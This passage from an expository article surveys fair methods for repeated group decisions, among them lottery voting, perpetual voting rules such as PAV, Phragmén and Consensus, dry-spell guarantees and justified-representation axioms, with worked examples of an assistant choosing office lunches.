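Lottery voting also has a practical advantage over cumulative rounding, because nobody has to decide which groups exist. Amar points out that under lottery voting, judges have less need to define which minorities deserve special protection. Similarly, an assistant that draws a name each week doesn't need to know whether the pizza lovers are one group or two.

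The philosopher John Broome claims less for lotteries. In his theory, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have claims to something that can't be divided, he recommends a weighted lottery as a substitute, with each person's chance set by the strength of their claim. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* (2016) notes that critics have called such weighted lotteries unacceptable.

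Even on Broome's view, a lottery is only second best, as Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains. A lottery gives two people with equal claims equal chances, but only one of them gets the good, so it treats them equally in one respect and unequally in another. Giving the good to nobody would be perfectly fair but wasteful.

This matters for repeated decisions because a series of lunches, unlike a single lunch, can be divided among groups. If a lottery is only a substitute for proportional satisfaction, the case for it weakens once the assistant can satisfy the groups proportionally over ten weeks. Saunders similarly concedes that proportional outcomes might be ideal and that proportional chances may be the best approximation where such outcomes are impossible.

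He still rejects taking turns, because turns are hard to organise when groups are not fixed and because each group would try to schedule important decisions for its own turn. The second objection has some force, since a group whose turns all fall on trivial questions can win its share of rounds and still have little influence. An independent draw in each round gives a group the same chance on important questions as on trivial ones, and no group can time important decisions for a round it knows it will win.

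### Do earlier losses count?

Suppose group C loses twenty fair, independent draws in a row. Whether it has a complaint depends on whether losing a fair draw ends its claim. Broome holds that taking part in a fair lottery gives a claim "surrogate satisfaction", so C's claim to each lunch would end when it lost the draw. The philosopher Gerard Vong distinguishes a claim to a fair procedure, which the draw satisfies, from a claim to the benefit itself, which remains even if the person loses.

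Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, examines this dispute through a case from Vong. Two sailors, A and B, fall into the sea, and the ship has one buoy. B wins a lottery for it, but before anyone throws the buoy, C and D fall in as well. If A has lost any claim and the other three draw again with equal chances, C and D each have a one-in-three chance overall, while A and B each had only one in six because they fell in earlier.

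Vong would rerun the lottery with all four sailors, which gives each a 25 percent chance, but B's win then has no effect. Le Blevennec prefers a weighted second lottery, based on a suggestion of Broome's. A stays out, B gets a 50 percent chance, and C and D get 25 percent each. Everyone's overall chance is still 25 percent, but B's win gives B a better chance than C or D in the second lottery.

The sailors' case shows that a series of draws can be unfair overall even if each draw is fair to the people in it. It does not show that losing last week should improve someone's chances this week, because the sailors are competing for a single buoy, whereas every lunch is a new good.

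Vong's distinction explains why C's twenty losses are troubling. C had a fair procedure in each of those weeks but no benefit. Correlated lotteries can provide both. Their drawback is that C sometimes knows in advance that it will lose, which is what Saunders dislikes about majority rule. But this drawback seems small, because a group that knows it will lose this week and win within the next few is much better off than a permanent minority.

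### When the draw picks an option most people reject

The office gets tacos or pizza at half its lunches, although at least 70 percent of the staff want something else on those days. This is the most obvious objection to a lottery, but it applies equally to taking turns, which gives B and C as many lunches as a lottery does. Anyone who thinks 20 percent of the staff should never prevail over the rest is objecting to proportional influence itself.

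The objection is stronger when an option is dangerous or unjust. Saunders replies that courts should remove options that violate people's rights, whether a minority or a majority supports them. He also suggests requiring a minimum level of support, such as 10 percent, before an option gets any chance. That would stop a few eccentrics from winning, but it could exclude many people. If twelve equal groups in an office each backed a different option, each option would have just over 8 percent support and none would qualify.

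He also limits his defence of lottery voting to cases where a persistent minority would otherwise always lose and no option is terrible. It is easier to justify when people trust each other and the stakes are fairly small, as when friends choose a restaurant. If different people win and lose from one vote to the next, he thinks majority rule may well be better, since it satisfies more people each time.

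Lotteries can also discourage compromise. Groups often need to make an offer that others can accept under majority rule, but under lottery voting a group may prefer to hold out for a chance of getting everything it wants. For example, if everyone in the office would be happy with curry but it is nobody's favourite, an assistant that draws a name and orders that person's favourite will never order curry.

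Approval ballots partly solve this problem. The budget rule from *Fair mixing* also works as a lottery, in which the assistant draws a name and orders whichever of that person's approved dishes has the most supporters overall. If all ten people approve curry, they get it every week. If the members of C approve only pizza, they keep their 20 percent chance of getting it.

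## Protecting people from long runs of losses: perpetual voting

A lottery that draws a new name each week can by chance give someone a long run of losses. Apportionment methods don't rely on chance, but someone must first sort people into groups that each want one thing. *Perpetual voting*, the model Lackner proposed in 2020, needs neither chance nor predefined groups. Most of its rules keep a separate account for each voter and use these accounts to make each decision.

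The same n voters take part in every round. The options and the subject may change between rounds, for example from lunch one day to the date of a meeting the next. Every voter submits an approval ballot that names at least one option, and the rule selects an outcome using only the current ballots and the record of past rounds. A voter wins a round if they approve the outcome and loses it otherwise.

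### What the three axioms protect against

Lackner proposes three axioms. *Simple proportionality* protects minorities against a majority that wins everything. It covers only the simplest case, in which n voters face the same options for n rounds, and each voter approves one option and never switches. A group of g voters who approve the same option must win exactly g rounds. In the ten-person office, the groups of 5, 3 and 2 people must win 5, 3 and 2 of the ten lunches, respectively.

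The *bounded dry spells* property protects individual voters. A rule has a dry-spell guarantee of d if no voter ever loses d rounds in a row. Here d may depend on how many voters there are, but not on how they vote or how long the series lasts. People who know they will win before long have a reason to keep taking part.

*Independence of uncontroversial decisions* protects against manipulation of the agenda. If a round has exactly one option that everybody approves, adding that round to the series must not change the outcome of any other round. Otherwise, whoever sets the agenda could add an undisputed decision to change the result of a disputed one.

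A stronger axiom would require every voter's number of wins to be in line with the support for their views, but Lackner shows that no voting rule can guarantee this. Suppose eight people vote on three yes-or-no questions and their ballots cover all eight possible combinations of answers. Half of the voters support each answer to each question, so every voter might expect to win at least one of the three. But whatever the outcomes are, one voter will have given the opposite answer to all three questions and won none of them.

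### Three ways of keeping accounts

*Perpetual PAV* is named after proportional approval voting, a method for electing committees. A voter who has won s rounds so far has a weight of 1/(s + 1). The option whose supporters have the highest total weight wins.

*Perpetual Phragmén* adapts a method that Edvard Phragmén devised in the 1890s for parliamentary elections. Every winning option creates a load of 1, which some of its supporters must carry:

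1. Every voter starts with a load of 0.
2. In each round, consider every set of voters who all approve some common option. Add 1 to the sum of their loads and divide by the number of voters in the set. This is the load each would have if they took on the new load and evened out their totals.
3. The set with the lowest result wins. Its common option becomes the outcome, and each of its members now has the load from step 2. Other loads don't change.

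*Perpetual Consensus* charges its winners equally:

1. Every voter starts with a weight of 1.
2. The option whose supporters have the highest total weight wins. Voters with negative weights count as zero.
3. The winning option's supporters with positive weights pay n between them, in equal parts. Then every voter gains 1.

The payments cancel out the gains, so the weights always add up to n.

A simpler rule, *Perpetual Reset*, adds 1 to a voter's weight after each loss and returns it to 1 after each win.

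### Four lunches under three rules

*Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2023) gives an example that shows how these rules differ. In this version, adapted to lunches, four colleagues approve the following dishes.

| Round | Kim | Leo | Mia | Noor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curry | Curry | Noodles | Pizza, tacos |
| 2 | Curry | Curry, noodles, pizza | Tacos | Pizza |
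| 3 | Curry | Noodles, pizza | Curry, pizza | Noodles |
| 4 | Curry | Noodles | Pizza | Tacos |

If the dish with the most approvals wins and ties go to the alphabetically first dish, they eat curry four times. Kim wins every round and Noor wins none. The next table shows the results under Phragmén and Consensus with the same tie-breaking rule. It lists the accounts in the order Kim, Leo, Mia, Noor.

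| Round | Phragmén winner | Loads afterwards | Consensus winner | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curry | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | Curry | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| 2 | Pizza | 0.5, 0.75, 0, 0.75 | Pizza | 1, 1, 3, −1 |
| 3 | Curry | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | Curry | 0, 2, 2, 0 |
| 4 | Curry | 1.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | Noodles | 1, −1, 3, 1 |

In round 2, a second curry would raise Kim's and Leo's loads to (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, and tacos would raise Mia's to 1. Pizza would raise Leo's and Noor's only to (1 + 0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.75, so Phragmén picks pizza. Under Consensus, Kim and Leo have no weight left in round 2, so curry scores 0. Pizza and tacos tie at 2, and pizza wins the tie-break. Consensus then deducts the full 4 from Noor's weight, because Leo also likes pizza but has no weight to deduct from.

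PAV picks the same first three dishes. Kim and Leo have then won twice, and Mia and Noor once. In round 4 each person wants a different dish, and each of the three rules picks a different winner. PAV favours Mia and Noor because they have fewer wins, and Mia's pizza wins the tie. Phragmén treats all four as equal because each has carried the same load, and Kim wins the tie. Consensus favours Mia and also Leo, because it deducted nothing from him for his second win, and Leo wins the tie.

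### Which rule meets which axiom

The table combines results from Lackner and from both papers by Lackner and Maly. The last two columns assume that preferences never change.

| Rule | Simple proportionality | Independence of uncontroversial decisions | Dry-spell guarantee | Lower quota | Upper quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals wins | No | Yes | None | No | No |
| Perpetual PAV | Yes | No | None | Yes | No |
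| Perpetual Reset | No | No | 2n − 2 | No | No |
| Perpetual Phragmén | Yes | No | 2n − 1 | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Consensus | Yes | If all weights are positive | (n² + 3n)/4 | No | Yes |
| Rotating dictator | Yes | No | n | No | No |

The agenda problem is easy to produce under PAV. Suppose three of four people want noodles and one wants tacos. With ties going to noodles, the first three lunches are noodles and the fourth is tacos. If someone adds a unanimous decision at the start, everyone begins the lunches with one win. By the fourth lunch, the noodle lovers have a weight of 1/5 each, or 3/5 together, and the taco lover has 1/2, so noodles win again. Adding the unanimous decision has made the taco lover lose all four lunches.

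Lackner and Maly list Consensus as satisfying this axiom without qualification. They argue that in a unanimous round each voter loses 1 and gains 1, so no weight changes. But a voter whose weight is zero or negative loses nothing, so the others lose more. Suppose two voters disagree and the first wins, which leaves weights of 0 and 2. In a unanimous round the second voter then loses the full 2 and both voters gain 1, so the weights become 1 and 1. The second voter was certain to win the next dispute before the unanimous round, but can now lose it on a tie.

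Reducing every supporter's weight, however low it already is, would fix this problem but create another. The weight of a voter who approves everything could fall without limit, and if their tastes then narrowed, they could keep losing until it recovered. So, at least with these two versions of the rule, a system can have full independence or a dry-spell guarantee, but not both.

### Why counting wins or losses is not enough

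A rule is easier for voters to follow if their weight depends only on how many rounds they have won, as under PAV, or only on how many they have lost. Lackner and Maly prove that no rule of either kind can bound dry spells, because a total does not include when the wins or losses happened.

Suppose two voters disagree in each of the first 100 rounds, and a third agrees with whichever of them is about to win. Under PAV, the first two take turns and win 50 rounds each, while the third wins all 100. From then on, the first two agree with each other and disagree with the third. Each of them has a weight of 1/51, so together they outweigh the third voter's 1/101. They win more than 150 rounds in a row before the third voter wins again. A longer first phase makes this run of losses longer, even with only three voters.

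Rules that count only losses fail in much the same way. The third voter has never lost, so their weight is still at its starting value, while at least one of the other two has lost 50 times or more. The third voter has to lose about as many times before they can win again.

People can disagree about how much sympathy a voter deserves for losing 150 rounds in a row after winning the previous hundred. But the old wins may not be much comfort to that voter, which matters if the aim is to keep people taking part.

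Rules that count only losses also always fail simple proportionality, but rules that count only wins can satisfy it. Lackner and Maly give the exact condition. If w(s) is the weight of a voter with s wins, then x·w(x) must be less than (y + 1)·w(y) for all whole numbers x, y ≥ 0. This means a group of x people that has already won its x rounds must weigh less than any group that is still one win short. PAV passes because the first group weighs x/(x + 1), which is less than 1, while the second weighs exactly 1.

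### How long a dry spell can last

Phragmén's guarantee holds because voters' loads never differ by more than 1. Any voter could carry the whole load for an option they like, which would raise their load by 1. The rule always picks the option with the lowest resulting load, so no winner ends a round with a load more than 1 above anyone else's.

If one voter keeps losing, their load stays the same. The other n − 1 voters each start at most 1 below that load and can rise to at most 1 above it, so together they can take on at most 2(n − 1) units. Each round adds one unit, so the losing voter must win by round 2n − 1.

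In an office of ten, nobody can lose more than 18 rounds in a row. A run of 18 can happen if all ten people want different dishes and one of them wins the first round, then loses every tie. If the assistant instead draws a name each week, a person with unique tastes has about a 14 percent chance of losing any given 19 rounds in a row.

Perpetual Reset has a slightly better guarantee of 2n − 2, which is also exact, but it is not proportional. Suppose three of six people want dish a and the other three want b, c and d respectively. The first six winners are a, a, a, b, a and c. The group of three gets four rounds instead of three, and the person who wants d gets none.

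For Consensus, Lackner proves a guarantee of (n² + 3n)/4, or about 32 rounds for ten people. By then, a voter who has lost every round holds more than half of all the positive weight and can decide the outcome alone. The true limit may be lower, since Lackner leaves open whether a guarantee proportional to n is possible.

### The rotating dictator

The shortest possible guarantee is n rounds, because n people who all want different things need n rounds to win once each. A very crude rule achieves this by having voters take turns picking the outcome in a fixed order. Lackner and Maly call it the *rotating dictator*.

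It even satisfies simple proportionality, since a group of g people gets g turns over n rounds. But it can violate both quota bounds before the n rounds are over. Suppose two of five people want noodles, three want tacos, and the noodle lovers go first. After two rounds, the noodle lovers have won twice with a quota of 0.8, which exceeds their upper quota of 1. The other three have won nothing with a quota of 1.2, which is below their lower quota of 1.

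Only the person whose turn it is has any say under this rule, which is another flaw. If nine people want curry and the tenth wants pizza, they all get pizza whenever it is the tenth person's turn. Lackner and Maly call a round *dictatorial* if only one voter approves the winner while all the others agree on something else. They prove that, under any rule with a guarantee of n, voters' preferences can force an endless series of such rounds. Suppose all n voters want different things in the first n rounds, so each must win exactly once. In every later round, suppose the voter who has waited longest wants one thing and everyone else wants another. That voter has lost n − 1 rounds in a row and cannot lose again, so their choice must win.

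Allowing longer dry spells makes dictatorial rounds less frequent but cannot eliminate them. Under any rule that limits dry spells, some voter can reach the limit just when everyone else agrees on a different option, and the rule must then side with that voter.

Still, as Borodin and Lueger (2026) point out in *Online Temporal Voting*, nobody can gain under the rotating dictator by misreporting their preferences, since a ballot matters only on the voter's own turn. The rule also keeps a group from falling far behind its quota in a long series, because after q full cycles any group of g people has won at least q·g rounds. In a short series, a group can do badly. With two rounds and ten people, a group of five gets nothing if the other five come first in the order.

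### Lower quota or upper quota

When preferences never change, the better rules become familiar apportionment methods. Under PAV, a group of g people with s wins has a total weight of g/(s + 1), which is its D'Hondt score. Under Phragmén, one more win would give each member a load of (s + 1)/g, which is lowest for the group with the highest D'Hondt score. Under Consensus, the group's total weight grows by g each round and falls by n when it wins. This total divided by n is the group's balance in Frege's method. PAV and Phragmén therefore satisfy lower quota but not upper quota, while Consensus satisfies upper quota but not lower quota.

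Lackner and Maly extend both bounds to changing preferences for what they call *closed groups*, whose members submit identical ballots in every round and never approve anything that an outsider approves. Phragmén still guarantees each closed group at least its lower quota, and Consensus still never gives a closed group more than its upper quota.

PAV now fails both bounds. Suppose four people want four different things for three rounds, and the first three people win one round each. In round 4, these three agree on an option. Each has a weight of 1/2, so together they outvote the fourth person by 1.5 to 1. The fourth person's quota has reached 1, but they have won nothing. Phragmén and Consensus would both have given round 4 to the fourth person.

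The 2023 paper also shows that Phragmén and Consensus differ in principle as well as in formula. It defines *perpetual priceability*, a general principle based on Phragmén's loads. In this model, all voters have the same budget, each winning option costs 1, and only voters who approve an option can pay for it. The budget may grow from round to round only as much as necessary, so a rule may not choose an option if supporters of another could have paid for theirs with a smaller budget.

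Phragmén satisfies this principle, and any rule that does so guarantees closed groups their lower quota. But no such rule can also satisfy upper quota. In the office of twenty, suppose sixteen people share one taste and the other four each have their own. The sixteen can buy their first lunch when each has a budget of 1/16, and their tenth when each has 10/16, while each of the other four needs a budget of 1 to buy a lunch. A priceable rule therefore has to give the sixteen all of the first ten lunches, although their quota is 8.

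Both principles have some appeal. Under priceability, people pay for the decisions they enjoy, and each person pays less when a decision is shared. Upper quota limits what a group can take, however little each member pays. In this office, Phragmén acts like D'Hondt and Consensus acts like Frege's method, so small groups can wait longer under Phragmén than under Consensus. Phragmén still has a much better proven dry-spell guarantee for an office of this size.

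Lackner and Maly leave open whether any rule can satisfy both quota bounds for closed groups, and suggest Balinski and Young's quota method as a starting point. Closed groups are rare in practice, since colleagues who usually agree will sometimes differ. Chandak and colleagues study guarantees called justified representation, which also cover groups that agree on only some decisions.

### Voters who come and go

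The model assumes that the same people vote every time. If they don't, a rule's running totals can give some of them far too much influence. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, consider what happens when a rule treats an absent voter's ballot as empty. Under Consensus, the absent voter gains 1 unit of weight every round and never loses any. Someone who misses ten rounds in a ten-person office returns with 10 more units of weight, as much as the whole office had at the start. Under Phragmén, absent voters take on no load while other people's loads grow.

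Newcomers cause the same problem. Suppose a ten-person office has used Phragmén for 100 rounds and everyone has a load of 10. A new colleague who starts at 0 would win the next ten rounds, whatever the others want. Starting newcomers at the average load would avoid this, but they would then carry load from decisions they had no part in.

Shah and colleagues propose that a model of each absent person's preferences should vote for them. Unlike the virtual voters in the food-donation system, these delegates vote only when their person is away. In simulations with 20 voters and 50 rounds, inequality of influence and the longest dry spells stayed fairly stable until people missed more than half of the rounds, after which the models had too few ballots to learn from. The test favoured the delegates because the simulated voters judged options by a weighted sum of five features, exactly the kind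 of preference the delegates learn, and real people may be harder to predict.

### Keeping everyone's total losses low

Phragmén's guarantee of one win every 2n − 1 rounds is weak. With ten voters, a person could lose 18 of every 19 rounds without violating it. In *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025) seek a rule under which nobody loses more than a small fraction of all rounds.

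This is impossible if two people always want opposite things, since one of them must lose at least half the time. The answer therefore depends on how often people conflict. A set of voters is in conflict in a round if no option satisfies all of them. With k options per round, the *conflict number* C is the largest number of rounds in which any one set of at most k voters is in conflict. With two options, C is essentially the number of disagreements between the two voters who disagree most often.

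The main theorem states that for every k there is a constant W > 0 such that, for any n voters, T rounds and conflict number C, some strategy limits every voter's losses to at most

T^(1 − 1/k) · C^(1/k) · (ln n · ln C)^W.

C must be at least 2 here because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If C stays fixed while T grows, the fraction of rounds lost approaches zero. With two options, the number of losses grows roughly with the square root of T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 100 losses in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million.

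No strategy can improve on this dependence on T. With two options, suppose there are two groups of M people and T = M² rounds. In each round, one member of the first group rejects the first option, one member of the second group rejects the second, and everyone else is happy with both. Each pair of people from different groups meets in exactly one round, so the conflict number is 1. Someone loses in every round, so there are M² losses among 2M people. At least one person must therefore lose at least M/2 times, which is half the square root of T.

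The proof of the main theorem shows that a good strategy exists but gives no practical way to find it, short of searching through every possible course of the game. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also give a rule that is easy to run. It multiplies a voter's weight by a fixed factor slightly above 1 after each loss, and picks the option whose opponents have the least total weight. Its guarantee is weaker, with losses growing as T^(1 − 1/(k+1)), or T^(2/3) for two options. Because the rule counts only losses, it also fails simple proportionality and has no dry-spell guarantee when conflicts are frequent.

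The factor has to be small, because too much concern for the worst-off can backfire. Suppose a rule always satisfies the voter with the most losses, unless there is a tie. In the first round, two people disagree and one of them loses, while everyone else is happy with either option. In the next round, the loser wants pizza and everyone else, apart from the first winner, wants only curry. The rule has to choose pizza, so everyone who wanted curry loses. Now everyone except the first winner has one loss, and the same two steps can begin again with another pair. After T rounds, someone has lost about half the time, although no pair has disagreed more than once.

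These results help people who are usually easy to please and whose disagreements keep shifting. They give no protection to a permanent minority, which conflicts with the majority in every round. Its conflict number is T, so the theorem's limit allows it to lose every round.

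## Groups that agree on only some decisions

Sharing decisions proportionally is easier among closed groups, whose members vote identically every time. But most people belong to several groups, and their allies change from one decision to the next. Two colleagues who both want noodles may disagree about where to hold the summer party, and each may then side with someone who hates noodles. An assistant that sorted the staff into groups in advance would have to decide which of these alliances count.

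*Justified representation*, a family of axioms from the theory of committee elections, avoids that decision. It protects every set of voters that agrees, whether or not anyone thinks of them as a group. Ten people form 1,023 possible sets, including sets of one person, and the axioms apply to all of them.

### Four axioms

A group *agrees* in a round if all its members approve at least one option in common. If g of the n voters agree in k rounds, the group's *entitlement* is ⌊k·g/n⌋ rounds. This is the formula for lower quota, except that k counts only the rounds in which the group agrees. For example, a group that makes up 30 percent of the voters and agrees in ten out of twenty rounds is entitled to three rounds.

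The four main axioms are proportional justified representation (PJR), extended justified representation (EJR) and a weak form of each. T is the total number of rounds.

| Axiom | Groups it protects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weak PJR | Those that agree in all T rounds | In at least ⌊T·g/n⌋ rounds, some member approves the outcome |
| PJR | Those that agree in any k rounds | In at least ⌊k·g/n⌋ rounds, some member approves the outcome |
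| Weak EJR | Those that agree in all T rounds | One member approves at least ⌊T·g/n⌋ outcomes |
| EJR | Those that agree in any k rounds | One member approves at least ⌊k·g/n⌋ outcomes |

Chandak and colleagues renamed these axioms in 2025. The first version of their paper and the version they presented at a conference in 2024 used "EJR" for what is now called weak EJR, and "strong EJR" for what is now called EJR. They renamed the PJR axioms in the same way.

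This example, adapted from Chandak and colleagues, shows how the axioms differ. Four people share eight lunches and approve these dishes.

| Lunches | Kim | Leo | Mia | Noor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Curry, noodles | Noodles, pizza | Tacos | Tacos |
| 7 and 8 | Curry, noodles | Noodles, pizza | Soup | Salad |

Kim and Leo are half the voters and agree on noodles every time, so they are entitled to four lunches. Mia and Noor agree only six times, so PJR and EJR entitle them to three. The weak axioms give Mia and Noor nothing as a pair, although each is still entitled to two lunches as a group of one.

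Suppose the four eat curry twice, pizza twice, tacos twice, then soup once and salad once. This satisfies PJR, because Kim or Leo likes the food at four lunches, and Mia or Noor likes it at the other four. But Kim and Leo each like only two lunches, even though noodles would have pleased them both. EJR rules this out because it requires at least one of them to like four or more. Serving tacos at the first four lunches and noodles at the last four satisfies EJR, and everyone likes four lunches.

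### Why the axioms do not promise more

EJR guarantees the full entitlement to only one member of a group, because no rule can guarantee it to every member. Suppose three people share three lunches. One wants only noodles, another wants only tacos, and the third likes both. The third person forms a pair with each of the others, and each pair is entitled to two lunches. To satisfy every member of both pairs, the assistant would need to choose noodles twice and tacos twice, which is four lunches when there are only three.

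EJR also guarantees something to the remaining members, because it applies to every smaller group within a group that agrees. Suppose six people out of ten agree at all ten lunches. EJR requires that one of them like at least six of the lunches. The other five also form a group that agrees, so one of them must like at least five, and so on down to the last person, who must like at least one. The six people therefore like an average of at least 3.5 lunches each.

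A group's entitlement shrinks when its members agree less often. This may seem harsh, but a more generous rule can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose a third of the voters were entitled to win a third of all the rounds, as long as they agreed in that many. *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this fails. Six people share three rounds. In the first, every pair has an option that only those two approve. In the other two, all six want different things. Each pair is a third of the voters and agrees once, so it would be entitled to one win. But the three outcomes can please at most 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 people, which leaves at least one pair with no wins. Under the actual definition, a pair's entitlement is ⌊1 × 2/6⌋ = 0.

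### Deciding online

Chandak and colleagues show that Phragmén's rule, an online rule that spreads a load of 1 over the supporters of each winning option, satisfies PJR. Bulteau and colleagues, who defined the two PJR axioms in 2021, had conjectured that no efficient algorithm could find an outcome that satisfies even weak PJR.

Suppose four of ten people agree in five rounds. Their entitlement is ⌊5 × 4/10⌋ = 2, but only one outcome pleases any of them.

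1. The four carry load only for outcomes they approve, so their combined load is never more than 1.
2. In each of the five rounds, they could have taken on another unit for an option they all approve. This would have left them with at most (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2 each. The rule always picks the option with the lowest resulting load, so in these rounds nobody who took on load ended up with more than 1/2.
3. In at least four of the five rounds, none of the four approved the outcome. The other six people therefore had to carry at least 4 units from those rounds.
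4. Loads never fall, so each of the six can have taken on at most 1/2 in those rounds. That makes 3 units at most, which is a contradiction.

The general proof is the same. If a group of g members gets less than its entitlement of ℓ, the rounds it loses create at least k − ℓ + 1. But the outsiders can carry at most (n − g)·ℓ/g, which is no more than k − ℓ.

Phragmén's rule does not satisfy weak EJR. Suppose ten people share ten lunches and their tastes never change.

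| People | Dishes they approve |
|---|---|
| 3 | Noodles, tacos |
| 4 | Noodles, pizza |
| 2 | Tacos, pizza |
| 1 | Tacos |

The rule alternates between noodles and tacos. Six people like pizza, so weak EJR requires that at least one of them like six lunches, but each likes only five. The outcome still satisfies PJR, because every lunch pleases some of the six.

Whether a different online rule could satisfy weak EJR seems to be an open question. Chandak and colleagues prove that such a rule would also solve a well-known open problem about committees, because it would yield a method for electing committees that satisfies the corresponding axiom and is *committee monotone*, meaning that enlarging the committee never removes a member. Borodin and Lueger still listed the question as open in March 2026, and nobody seems to have resolved it since. There is some reason for pessimism, because *Committee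 Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* (2024) shows that several fairness axioms adapted from approval voting conflict with committee monotonicity when voters rank the candidates. That result does not settle the question for approval ballots.

### Knowing the number of rounds

Weak EJR is achievable if the assistant knows how many rounds there will be. The *Method of Equal Shares*, which some cities use to let residents divide a budget among projects, works as follows here:

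1. Each of the n voters starts with a budget of 1, and each decision costs n/T.
2. In each round, find the lowest limit on individual payments at which each option's supporters could cover the cost. Supporters who have less than the limit pay everything they have left.
3. The option with the lowest limit wins, and its supporters pay for it.
4. If no option's supporters can cover the cost, the method stops and some other rule decides the remaining rounds.

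In the last example, each lunch costs 1. Noodles cost each of their seven supporters 1/7, while tacos or pizza would cost each supporter 1/6, so noodles win the first seven lunches and use up those seven people's budgets. The other three people all like tacos, so they buy tacos for the last three lunches. Four of the six pizza lovers like seven lunches each, which is more than weak EJR requires.

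To see why the method always satisfies weak EJR, suppose that none of the six pizza lovers liked more than five lunches. At the end, at least one of them must have less than 1/6 left, because otherwise they could still afford a pizza lunch together. That person spent more than 5/6 on at most five lunches, and so paid more than 1/6 for one of them. Consider the first time any of the six paid more than 1/6. Until then, each had made at most five payments of at most 1/6, so each had at least 1/6 left and they could all have paid 1/6 for pizza. The method would then have chosen pizza or something cheaper, so nobody would have paid more than 1/6, which is a contradiction.

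This guarantee applies only at the end. After seven lunches of noodles, the three people who agree on tacos have had nothing they like, though they are already entitled to ⌊7 × 3/10⌋ = 2 lunches they like. If the lunches stopped there, they would never get them. Phragmén's rule would have served tacos three times by then. An online rule runs without information about which round is the last, so its guarantee must hold after every round, which makes PJR from an online rule stronger than PJR only at the end of a series.

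The Method of Equal Shares can also fail PJR. Suppose three people share six lunches. Kim wants tacos at the first three and is away for the last three, while Leo and Mia want noodles at all six. Each lunch costs 3/6 = 1/2. Kim would have to pay the full 1/2 for tacos, but Leo and Mia can split the cost of noodles and pay only 1/4 each.

| Lunch | Winner | Budgets left (Kim, Leo, Mia) |
|---|---|---|
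| 1 | Noodles | 1, 3/4, 3/4 |
| 2 | Noodles | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3 | Noodles | 1, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 4 | Noodles | 1, 0, 0 |
| 5 and 6 | Noodles, by default | 1, 0, 0 |

The method stops after lunch 4. Kim still has the whole budget but is absent and cannot spend it, and noodles are the only dish anyone present wants. Kim is a third of the voters and approved something in three rounds, so PJR required one lunch of tacos. Weak EJR required nothing because Kim did not vote in every round.

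This failure can happen even when no one is absent. Suppose 100 people make ten decisions, each person has a budget of 1, and each decision costs 10. In the first seven rounds, 70 people want one thing and 30 want another. In the last three, the 70 still agree, but the 30 all want different things. The 70 win the first seven rounds and use up their budgets. The 30 still have their full budgets, but none of them can buy a decision alone. The method stops, and most of the usual ways of finishing the series give the last three rounds to the 70 as well. The 30 therefore win no rounds, although they are entitled to ⌊7 × 0.3⌋ = 2.

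PJR fails only if the method stops early. If it decides every round, everyone has spent their whole budget on outcomes they approve, so in at least T·g/n rounds, someone in a group of g people must have approved the outcome. EJR can fail even when every round is decided. Suppose eight people share sixteen lunches. Five of them always agree with each other. The other three agree with each other at the first ten lunches, then each want something different at the last six. The five win the first ten lunches, and each of the three then buys two of the last six. The three are entitled to ⌊10 × 3/8⌋ = 3 lunches, but none of them likes more than two.

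### Knowing everything in advance

If the assistant has all the ballots before it makes its first decision, it can satisfy EJR, and therefore all four axioms, by using the offline version of proportional approval voting (PAV). For each possible sequence, PAV gives a voter who approves u of its outcomes a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u, then picks the sequence with the highest total. In the example with Kim, Leo, Mia and Noor, the sequence of curry, pizza, tacos, soup and salad scores 6.67, while four lunches each of tacos and noodles score 8.33, the maximum.

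Chandak and colleagues prove that this rule satisfies EJR by looking at what would happen if a group fell short. Suppose a group of g people agrees in k rounds and is entitled to ℓ, but no member approves as many as ℓ outcomes. For each of the k rounds, consider replacing the outcome with an option the whole group approves. Each member dislikes at least k − ℓ + 1 of the current outcomes in those rounds, and each replacement would add at least 1/ℓ to that member's score. An outsider who approves u outcomes would lose at most 1/u from any one replacement and has at most u outcomes to lose, so the k losses add up to at most 1. The gains therefore exceed the losses by at least

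g(k − ℓ + 1)/ℓ − (n − g) ≥ n/k.

So at least one of these replacements would raise the total score, which means that the sequence did not have the highest score.

Finding the best sequence is computationally hard, but the proof also shows that the assistant doesn't need it. The assistant can start with any sequence and change one decision at a time, as long as each change raises the score by at least n/T². This takes a manageable number of steps, at most about T² ln T, and the result still satisfies EJR.

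Elkind and colleagues show that an assistant can also set minimums for individuals, such as three lunches for Kim. If any EJR sequences meet those minimums, the assistant can find the one with the most approvals. Their method is practical only when there are few voters.

### What foresight is needed for

An assistant that can't see later ballots can't guarantee EJR, even if it knows the number of rounds. The proof by Elkind and colleagues uses eight people and eight lunches. At the first four lunches, everyone wants a different dish, so at most four people win. Suppose four different people do. From then on, those four all want the same dish, while the other four still want different dishes.

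Each of the four people who have not won yet is entitled to one lunch, so together they need all four that remain. That would leave each early winner with only one lunch they like. But the early winners now agree at four lunches and are half of the voters, so EJR requires that at least one of them like at least ⌊4 × 1/2⌋ = 2. If the assistant had chosen fewer than four different winners at the start, more than four people could still be waiting with only four lunches left.

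An assistant that knew the ballots in advance would have chosen the other four people's dishes first and then served the shared dish four times. PJR holds either way, because the early winners have liked four lunches between them.

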